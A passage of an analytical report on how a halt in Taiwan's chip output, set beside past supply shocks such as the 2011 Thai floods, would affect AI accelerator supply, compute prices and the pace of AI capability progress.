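### One-off savings or faster progress?

In a long shortage, how much hardware users save depends on whether they make a one-time efficiency gain or keep improving faster than before. Suppose the hardware needed per task normally halves every year. One extra halving would put users a year ahead of the trend and keep them there. If the shortage instead shortened the halving time to eight months, they would be only half a year ahead after one year, but a year and a half ahead after three.

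The evidence fits one-off savings better than a lasting faster trend. In both the cotton and rare-earth cases, patents surged and then fell back. Drive makers spent more on research after 2011, but storage costs did not return to their earlier rate of decline. DeepSeek's recent savings are large, but two releases in five months are too few to establish a faster trend. Its main training methods already existed or were in development elsewhere, so the restrictions probably sped up their adoption more than their invention.

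A forecast for a halt in chip supply could reasonably include large hardware savings in the first year, mostly in running models rather than training them, though some of those savings would have come anyway. There is little reason to assume that efficiency would keep improving faster than it would have without the halt. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, training efficiency would improve more slowly the longer compute stayed flat.

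## What could replace Taiwan's chip output, and how soon?

Factories outside Taiwan could not together replace its output of AI accelerators within a year. TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes the kind of processor that Nvidia uses, but nearly all the packaging that turns processors into accelerators happens in Taiwan. If a blockade ended with the fabs intact, exports could resume within months. If a war destroyed the fabs, accelerator supply would probably take three to five years to return to its earlier level, and the rest of the advanced chip industry would take longer.

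### How losing Taiwan differs from the earlier shocks

Hard drive makers needed three quarters to make up the 29% fall in shipments after the Thai floods. Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, so if its output stopped, makers elsewhere would have to raise theirs tenfold to replace it. Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives Taiwan a lower share, 62% of the capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) in 2024, but makers elsewhere would still need to produce 2.6 times as much.

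A computer maker could install a Seagate drive in place of a Western Digital one, but Samsung and Intel can't make an Nvidia processor until Nvidia redesigns it for their fabs.

The third difference is whether skilled staff would be available. At Renesas' Naka factory, engineers who knew the production line were there to direct the repairs. Bloomberg Economics thinks engineers may be reluctant to work while Taiwan is under siege. The Institute for Economics and Peace argues on its site Vision of Humanity that even if China captured the fabs intact, it would struggle to run them under sanctions and would probably lose many of the skilled workers.

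TSMC has already transferred some of its know-how outside Taiwan. Its first Arizona fab has yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. But TSMC achieved this with its Taiwanese organization available to help, so it isn't clear how well the Arizona fab would run without that help.

### What exists outside Taiwan in late 2026

The table draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* and 张.

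| Fab | Process | Status | Use for accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm | High-volume production since late 2024 | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | Installing machines; production due in the third quarter of 2027 | Newest Nvidia, Google and AMD designs |
| TSMC Arizona, third | 2 nm and its successor | Production due by the end of the decade | Future designs |
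| TSMC Japan, second | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 | Newest Nvidia, Google and AMD designs |
| TSMC Germany | 12–28 nm | Under construction | None of the leading designs |
| Samsung | 3 nm and newer | Producing | Only after a redesign |
| Intel | Roughly 2 nm class | Producing, mostly its own processors | Only after a redesign |

The date for Japan is less certain than the others. Tom's Hardware listed construction there as stalled, but TSMC told investors in October that the plan was going well.

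TSMC does not publish Arizona's current output. An early plan called for the first two fabs to make a combined 50,000 wafers a month, half the output of one of the company's largest sites in Taiwan, according to Allcom's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*. If the first fab accounts for half of that, it can make 25,000 a month. In 2025, the leading AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's 280,000 advanced processor wafers a month, or roughly 34,000. If the first Arizona fab made only AI chips, it could therefore supply about three-quarters of the wafers those designers used.

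But other customers already use the fab. GeekRadar reports that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If a wafer yields about 600 chips, Apple needs about 14,000 wafers a month, more than half of the assumed capacity. Nvidia could probably outbid Apple for some of those wafers. The industry's needs have also grown since 2025. High-performance computing, which includes ordinary server and PC processors as well as accelerators, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

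Packaging is harder to replace than wafer production. Stratechery notes that chips made in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, and TrendForce reports that the first batch for Apple, Nvidia and AMD did. TSMC has started building a packaging plant in Phoenix and wants to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). If Taiwan's plants stopped before then, Arizona could keep making processors, but nobody could turn them into accelerators in large numbers.

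Intel has its own advanced packaging, including a version called EMIB-T. When asked about Intel's packaging in July, TSMC said that packaging was still short and that new competitors would help it sell more wafers, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Intel's packaging could therefore partly replace CoWoS, but accelerator designers would have to adapt their packages first. Size may also limit which designs can move. In October TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, who has an interest in emphasizing his company's lead, said he knew of no other company mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest pattern a lithography machine can print at once.

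Huawei's accelerators are the main ones that could still ship in volume, but they make up only a small share of the world's output.

### Moving an accelerator to another foundry

An accelerator designer that lost TSMC would have to go through several steps before another foundry could deliver.

1. The designer has to get capacity. Samsung has commitments to other customers, and Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors. Its rival AMD depends on TSMC, so PC makers would want more from Intel's fabs at the same time as AI companies did.
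2. Engineers keep the chip's logic but redo the physical layout for the new foundry's process. They also have to replace ready-made blocks, such as the circuits that connect the processor to its memory. This work is a large part of the year or longer that a new design takes.
3. The foundry makes a new set of masks and runs test wafers. Each run takes months. If engineers find a serious fault, they need new masks and another run.
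4. The foundry raises the yield, and the designer tests the chips and their new package.

Moving a chip to a new process would take two years if the redesign took a year, two test runs took four months each, and making and packaging the first products took another four months. This is only an illustration, but it is consistent with Stratechery's judgment that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years.

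Yield is a particular problem for accelerators because their processors are so large. A simple model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here *A* is the chip's area in square centimeters and *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter.

| Defects per square centimeter | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² accelerator chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
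| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

A foundry with 0.5 defects per square centimeter could still sell phone chips, but almost none of its accelerator chips would be free of defects. Designers reduce the number of chips lost by including spare circuits and selling chips with some parts switched off. Even so, a rival's success with phone chips is weak evidence that it could quickly make accelerators.

Actual moves between foundries have been faster when companies prepared for them. In late 2021 Qualcomm launched a leading phone processor made by Samsung, and about six months later it announced a version made by TSMC. Work on the second version must have started well before the first launched. Nvidia also split one generation of chips between two foundries, with Samsung making the processors for its RTX 30 gaming cards and TSMC making the A100 for data centers. These cases show that a designer can work with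 a second foundry, but not how long an unplanned move would take. Even Nexperia's much simpler chips took more than half a year to reach trial production with new wafer suppliers.

Moving a chip between two TSMC fabs that use the same process is much easier than moving it to a different process, because the layout can stay the same. Customers still have to test their designs on each new line, according to GeekRadar. AMD has already validated its fifth-generation server processors at TSMC's fab in Phoenix.

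### How long new fabs take

Construction times vary across TSMC's recent projects. The dates come from the sources above, TSMC, Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) and Downing's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (2026).

| Fab | Start | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | Choice of site in 2020 | Late 2024 | More than 4 years |
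| Arizona, second | Construction under way before 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | More than 3½ years |
| Arizona, third | Groundbreaking in spring 2025 | By the end of the decade (planned) | About 4–5 years |
| Tainan, Taiwan | Announcement in October 2026 | First half of 2028 (planned) | 15–20 months |
| Texas (proposed) | Filing in November 2026 | 2031 (planned) | 4–5 years |

TSMC chose some of the delay in Arizona. It first planned to start 3-nanometer production there in 2026, later moved the date to 2028, and then brought it forward to 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). In an emergency, TSMC could probably build faster. The Tainan schedule shows how fast it can build with experienced builders and suppliers nearby, but a war over Taiwan would remove those advantages.

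A fab is far from ready when its building is finished. The second Arizona building was complete in 2025, about two years before its planned production date. According to 3DTested, builders install the remaining infrastructure and check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before they move in the production machines. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives September 2027 as the move-in date for the third fab, more than two years after groundbreaking.

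Lithography machines take 12–18 months to arrive in normal times, and in October 2026 TSMC's finance chief described equipment supply as tight. After a war, many companies would order at once. If the replacement fabs needed 150 extreme-ultraviolet machines and ASML could deliver 50 a year, delivering them all would take three years, however quickly the buildings went up.

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years for a new technology. This includes time to develop the manufacturing process, which isn't needed when copying an existing fab. Rebuilding TSMC's 4-nanometer capacity could therefore be much quicker, provided the engineers in Arizona had all the knowledge they needed. If they didn't, a rival would have to improve its own process instead.

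### What a blockade or a war would cost

Most published estimates measure the damage to the whole economy rather than to AI. Bloomberg Economics models a blockade and a war separately, and assumes for simplicity that each lasts a year.

| | Blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | Down 60% | Down 75% outside China |
| Output of other industries that use chips | Down 30% | Down 65% outside China |
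| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | Stops |
| World output in the first year | Down 5.3% | Down 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |

The war has larger effects partly because China stops exporting older types of chips, and because other countries' fabs lose Taiwanese materials and packaging. Bloomberg Economics estimates the effect on world output by assuming that each industry's production falls by the same percentage as its chip supply, then uses input-output tables to trace the effect on suppliers such as metal producers. It also estimates each industry's loss from reduced trade, but counts only the larger of the trade and chip losses. A separate model adds the effect of panic in financial markets.

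The assumption that output falls in proportion to chip supply is reasonable for the first months. Boehm and colleagues found roughly that pattern in American factories after the 2011 earthquake. Over a full year, the assumption may overstate the loss, because companies would reserve chips for their most valuable products, as carmakers did in 2021. It could also understate the loss if many products depend on chips that only Taiwan makes. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, world output would fall by more than 15% in the war scenario.

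Vision of Humanity reports a much lower cost for a blockade, at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output, in the first year. The two estimates differ even more on Taiwan's economy, which shrinks by nearly 40% in one and 12.5% in the other. Both put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion, but the wide gap for a blockade suggests that neither blockade figure is precise.

Industry estimates vary for similar reasons. According to a Semiconductor Industry Association report cited by Taipei Times, a year without Taiwan's chips would cost Taiwanese companies $42 billion in revenue and electronics companies up to $500 billion, or up to about $12 for each dollar of missing chips. The research firm Rhodium Group later estimated that a year-long blockade would cost industries that use the chips $1.6 trillion, according to Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*

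A study by staff at the US International Trade Commission estimates that a major disruption of trade with Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips for American manufacturers by 59%, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. Taiwan made 44% of the logic chips the United States imported, and the study assumes that American fabs could raise their output by at most 5%. If supply fell by the full 44%, a 59% price rise would imply an elasticity of demand of about 1.3. The elasticity would be lower if chips from other countries filled part of the gap. The price estimate is an average over all logic chips, many of them old and cheap, so it is a poor guide to accelerators, for which the missing share would be far larger.

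The speed of recovery depends mainly on whether the fabs survive. Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks of a blockade. Once the blockade ended, restarting exports could take months if the fabs had stood idle for lack of imported materials. There is no direct precedent for this. TSMC recovered within days after its earthquakes, but its machines had not been idle for long. A blockade would probably end sooner than the assumed year, because one side would break it or back down.

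### A handful of years or fifteen?

Forecasts of how long the world would take to recover from losing Taiwan's fabs range widely. Some forecasters expect advanced AI to be delayed by a few years. The most pessimistic claim is that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

The 15-year claim is hard to reconcile with Taiwan's share of all chips, which ITIF puts at 18%. Losing only Taiwan's chips would leave 82% of world output. Production could fall much further in a wider war, as in the Bloomberg Economics scenario, but much of that loss comes from blocked trade, which could resume after the fighting. The slump would last 15 years only if other countries' fabs also went without Taiwanese materials for that long, even though new plants have taken about five years at most.

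Replacing all of Taiwan's advanced capacity could still take a decade. That capacity is 90% of the 2025 total, or about 250,000 wafers a month, equivalent to ten fabs of 25,000 each. TSMC eventually aims for at least 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, but has given no date.

AI companies could recover sooner, because they need only part of this capacity and can outbid phone makers for it. Packaging would hold them back first. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity nearly fivefold in the two years after 2023, although it did so in Taiwan with its full staff. It plans to open its Phoenix packaging plant within about two years, and its second Arizona fab should be producing 3-nanometer wafers by then. Fabs ordered right after the loss could follow in another two years or so. On this basis, AI companies would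 recover in an estimated three to five years.

It assumes the war does not spread to South Korea. In an earlier estimate from 2024, Bloomberg Economics projected that output of advanced electronics would fall by 85% instead of 60% if a war also cut off most South Korean production. Accelerator makers would then also lose most of their high-bandwidth memory, and new processor fabs would not help until someone replaced that supply.

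## What do the past cases imply for AI compute prices and growth?

In a simple model of the world's stock of AI chips, a shock the size of a factory fire would set AI compute back by about half a month, and one the size of the 2011 floods by about two months. In the same model, losing nine-tenths of accelerator output for three years would set it back by two to three years, though this estimate depends heavily on how fast the surviving factories could expand. Prices are harder to estimate because, for a loss that large, the price formula can give figures nobody would pay.

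### A model of the stock

The model has one equation:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + new chips

Sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. The model therefore assumes that both the stock of chips and the flow of new ones normally grow 2.5-fold a year.

Here, 100 represents the stock of AI compute at the start of a shock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, 100 represents the equivalent of roughly 50 million H100s today. An error in the 50 million figure would not change the delays or price increases.

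Epoch AI's sales data don't subtract retired chips, but its *Methodology* puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. The model retires every chip at 4.5 years, the midpoint of that range. Few chips are that old in a stock that grows this fast, so in a normal year the model starts with a stock of 100, retires 2.5, adds 152.5 and ends with 250.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 2.5-fold a year | Current sales data |
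| Life of a chip | 4.5 years | Middle of Epoch AI's range |
| Fire | A fifth of output lost for three months | Length from the Naka fire; share is a guess |
| Flood | A quarter lost for a year | Rounded from the fall in drive shipments in 2011–12 |
| Loss of Taiwan | Nine-tenths lost for three years | Taiwan's share of advanced chips; low end of the estimated replacement time |
| Elasticity of demand | 0.5, 1 or 1.4 | Spot drive prices in 2011; a fixed chip budget; average drive prices in 2011 |
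| Growth of surviving output | 2.5-fold a year | Guess |

The losses are shares of accelerator output, not of wafers, because AI chip designers could replace some lost wafers by outbidding phone makers.

### Three shocks

The prices in the table are multiples of what a new chip would have cost without the shock.

| | Fire | Flood | Loss of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end | 121 | 212 | 225 |
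| Stock without the shock | 126 | 250 | 1,563 |
| Delay | 0.6 months | 2.2 months | 25 months |
| Price at elasticity 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 100 |
| Price at elasticity 1 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Price at elasticity 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

The stock still more than doubles in three years without Taiwan, but it would otherwise have grown almost 16-fold.

The delay shrinks afterwards if a damaged factory returns to the output it would have had anyway, because the missing chips become a smaller share of a growing stock. The delay would be down to about 0.3 months a year after the fire began, and to 0.8 months a year after the flood ended.

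Taiwan's output could not return that way. After three years of normal growth, world output would have been almost 16 times as large, and the surviving factories would be making only a tenth of that. They could hardly increase production tenfold at once. If their output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the delay would lengthen from 25 months to about 30 and then stay there. A lasting delay therefore comes mainly from the setback to building new capacity, and less from the chips not made during the shock.

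### Why rents would rise later than purchase prices

Rental prices depend on the total stock of installed chips, because customers can rent time on almost any of them, including old ones. Purchase prices depend instead on the flow of new chips, which drops as soon as a shock begins.

The price formula can also be used to estimate rents if *s* is the shortfall in the stock. At an elasticity of 1, rents at the end of the fire would be 4% higher than without it, while prices for new chips would be 25% higher. At the end of the flood, rents would be 18% higher. These estimates assume that renters respond to price as hardware buyers do, which none of the past cases tested.

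After three years without most of Taiwan's output, chip rents would be seven times what they would otherwise have been. But the rent for a given chip normally falls by about 24% a year, so an H100's rent would only triple, from $2.95 an hour in late November 2026 to about $8.90, slightly above the 2023 peak.

Rents also limit what a sensible buyer would pay. An H100 rented out at $2.95 an hour earns about $6,500 in three months, or 26% of a $25,000 purchase price. A buyer who trusted the burned factory to reopen on time would wait if the price rose much more than 26%. The formula's 25% rise at an elasticity of 1 is therefore believable, but its 56% rise at 0.5 is believable only if buyers panic. A year's rent roughly equals the purchase price, so all the flood prices are possible.

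The same comparison shows where the formula fails for the loss of Taiwan. The table gives the price of a $25,000 chip and the rent it would earn over the three years, before electricity and other costs.

| Elasticity | Price from the formula | Rent over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.5 million | $640,000 |
| 1 | $250,000 | $160,000 |
| 1.4 | $130,000 | $113,000 |

The chip would still be worth something after three years, so a price of $130,000 is plausible and $250,000 might be. Nobody would pay $2.5 million. At that price, buyers would also have to spend ten times as much as usual in total for a tenth of the chips. Accelerator sales were already hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so this would take trillions of dollars a year. The past cases offer some guidance on a loss of a quarter of the chips but none on a loss of nine-tenths, and the formula becomes unreliable somewhere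 between the two.

Nvidia and TSMC might also keep rationing their output, and part of the increase would then appear as longer queues and higher resale prices.

The formula also keeps demand fixed, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If that continued, rents during a shock would be higher than estimated here. A war over Taiwan could have the opposite effect by causing a deep recession, which would leave AI companies with less money to spend.

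### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows the delay in months after changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Fire | Flood | Loss of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.2 | 25 |
| Normal growth is 3.3-fold a year | 0.5 | 1.9 | 21 |
| Normal growth is 1.65-fold a year | 0.6 | 2.8 | 36 |
| The loss lasts twice as long | 1.0 | 3.1 | 30 |
| Surviving output does not grow | 0.8 | 5.3 | 36 |
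| Buyers hold a reserve of three months' supply | 0 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Owners retire no chips during the shock | 0.5 | 2.0 | 24 |

**Growth without the shock.** The faster rate is Epoch AI's average since 2022. The slower one comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The forecast is for yearly growth to fall from about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on lithography machines. World capacity, measured in electrical power, would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, an average of 1.65-fold a year. Computing power would grow faster, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

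If growth is slower, losing Taiwan leaves the stock of AI compute 78% below its expected level instead of 86%, but the delay is 11 months longer because each lost year of growth takes longer to recover.

Growth in compute also depends on the measure used. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. A year without new chips would leave that capacity 78% below trend, compared with 62% for arithmetic speed.

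**Time to recover.** The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that rivals would need only 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and calls for proper modelling of how a conflict would affect AI. If surviving factories kept producing a tenth of the world's pre-war output, a 20-month loss would cause a 19-month delay, and a three-year loss would cause a 36-month delay.

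The results therefore depend most on a guess about how fast surviving output grows. The 25-month estimate assumes that factories outside Taiwan raise their combined output almost 16-fold in three years, passing the world's pre-war total after two and a half years. Replacing the lost output would probably take longer, three to five years, so 36 months is the safer estimate.

**Chips in inventory.** Some of the chips sold are not running yet. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in use at that point. If it takes six months, about 12 million were. The cloud provider CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in early 2025, but later that year it took only weeks. If deliveries stopped, chips awaiting installation would keep the number in use growing for a while, but this would only postpone the shortage because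 no new chips would replace them in inventory.

A real reserve would have to be held in addition to these chips. A reserve equal to three months of sales at the starting rate would cover the whole loss from the fire and more than half of the loss from the flood, but it would shorten the delay from losing Taiwan by only about a month.

**Longer use of old chips.** Retirements barely matter in a short shock. If an outage lasted five years and surviving output did not grow, every prewar chip would pass the age of 4.5 years. The stock would shrink to 42, and the delay would reach 71 months, compared with 55 months if owners kept every chip running. Some chips would fail, but nobody knows how many, because few accelerators have had to run that long.

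The model includes the amount of hardware but not how efficiently people use it. If users halved the hardware they need per task, beyond the savings they would have made anyway, it would have the same effect as doubling the stock and would shorten the delay by nine months. In a long shock, efficiency gains of this size would therefore help far more than a three-month reserve.

### How slower compute delays AI progress

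METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take humans. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow this growth somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown.

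Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate a larger effect. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*C* is the compute used for training, *A* is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect, and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The second equation describes how quickly algorithms improve. *λ* determines how much more experiments speed this up, and *β* determines how much harder new ideas become to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at *λ/β* times that rate.

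Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute have grown at roughly constant rates. In the model, this is possible only if *F* is a power law, meaning that each doubling of *A × C* multiplies the horizon by the same factor. It follows that

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. A straight line on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. However, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the trend levels off slightly for the largest models.

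They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer still, and the one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

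The model's main weakness is its assumption that only compute limits research, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Adding AI systems that do research could change the result more, and METR expected them to speed up progress substantially once horizons reached tens of hours. But these systems also run on chips, so a shortage would limit how many a company could use.

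If research compute rises and falls with the world's stock of compute, then under the rule, any delay in compute delays capabilities by the same amount. Without a shock, AI systems would progress from one-day tasks to 35-day tasks in three years. If a shock removed nine-tenths of chip output and the remaining tenth grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach only three-day tasks in that time, 25 months behind the path without a shock.

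This probably overstates the effect of a sudden halt. Under the rule, progress stops when compute stops growing, but under the model's own equation for algorithms, it slows gradually. If compute stayed flat for three years and *β* were 1 (an illustrative value), algorithms would still become almost five times as efficient. Normally they would become 43 times as efficient, based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of about 3.5-fold improvement a year. The fivefold gain equals about seven months of ordinary progress, so a three-year halt would delay capabilities by about two years and five months. The gain would be smaller if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the most valuable algorithms need growing compute to deliver their benefits.

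Leading AI companies could also protect their research by taking compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. If two companies that together had a fifth of the world's compute raised their share to two-fifths during the loss of Taiwan, their delay would fall from 25 months to 16, assuming their share would otherwise have stayed the same. But OpenAI and Anthropic are already growing faster than the industry, so the share they could take from others shrinks each year.

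A company can also move compute from experiments to training. If training takes a tenth of its research compute, the company could triple its largest training run by giving up 22% of its experiments. Epoch AI thinks such shifts could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in total compute slows. Running fewer experiments would later leave the company with fewer new algorithms.
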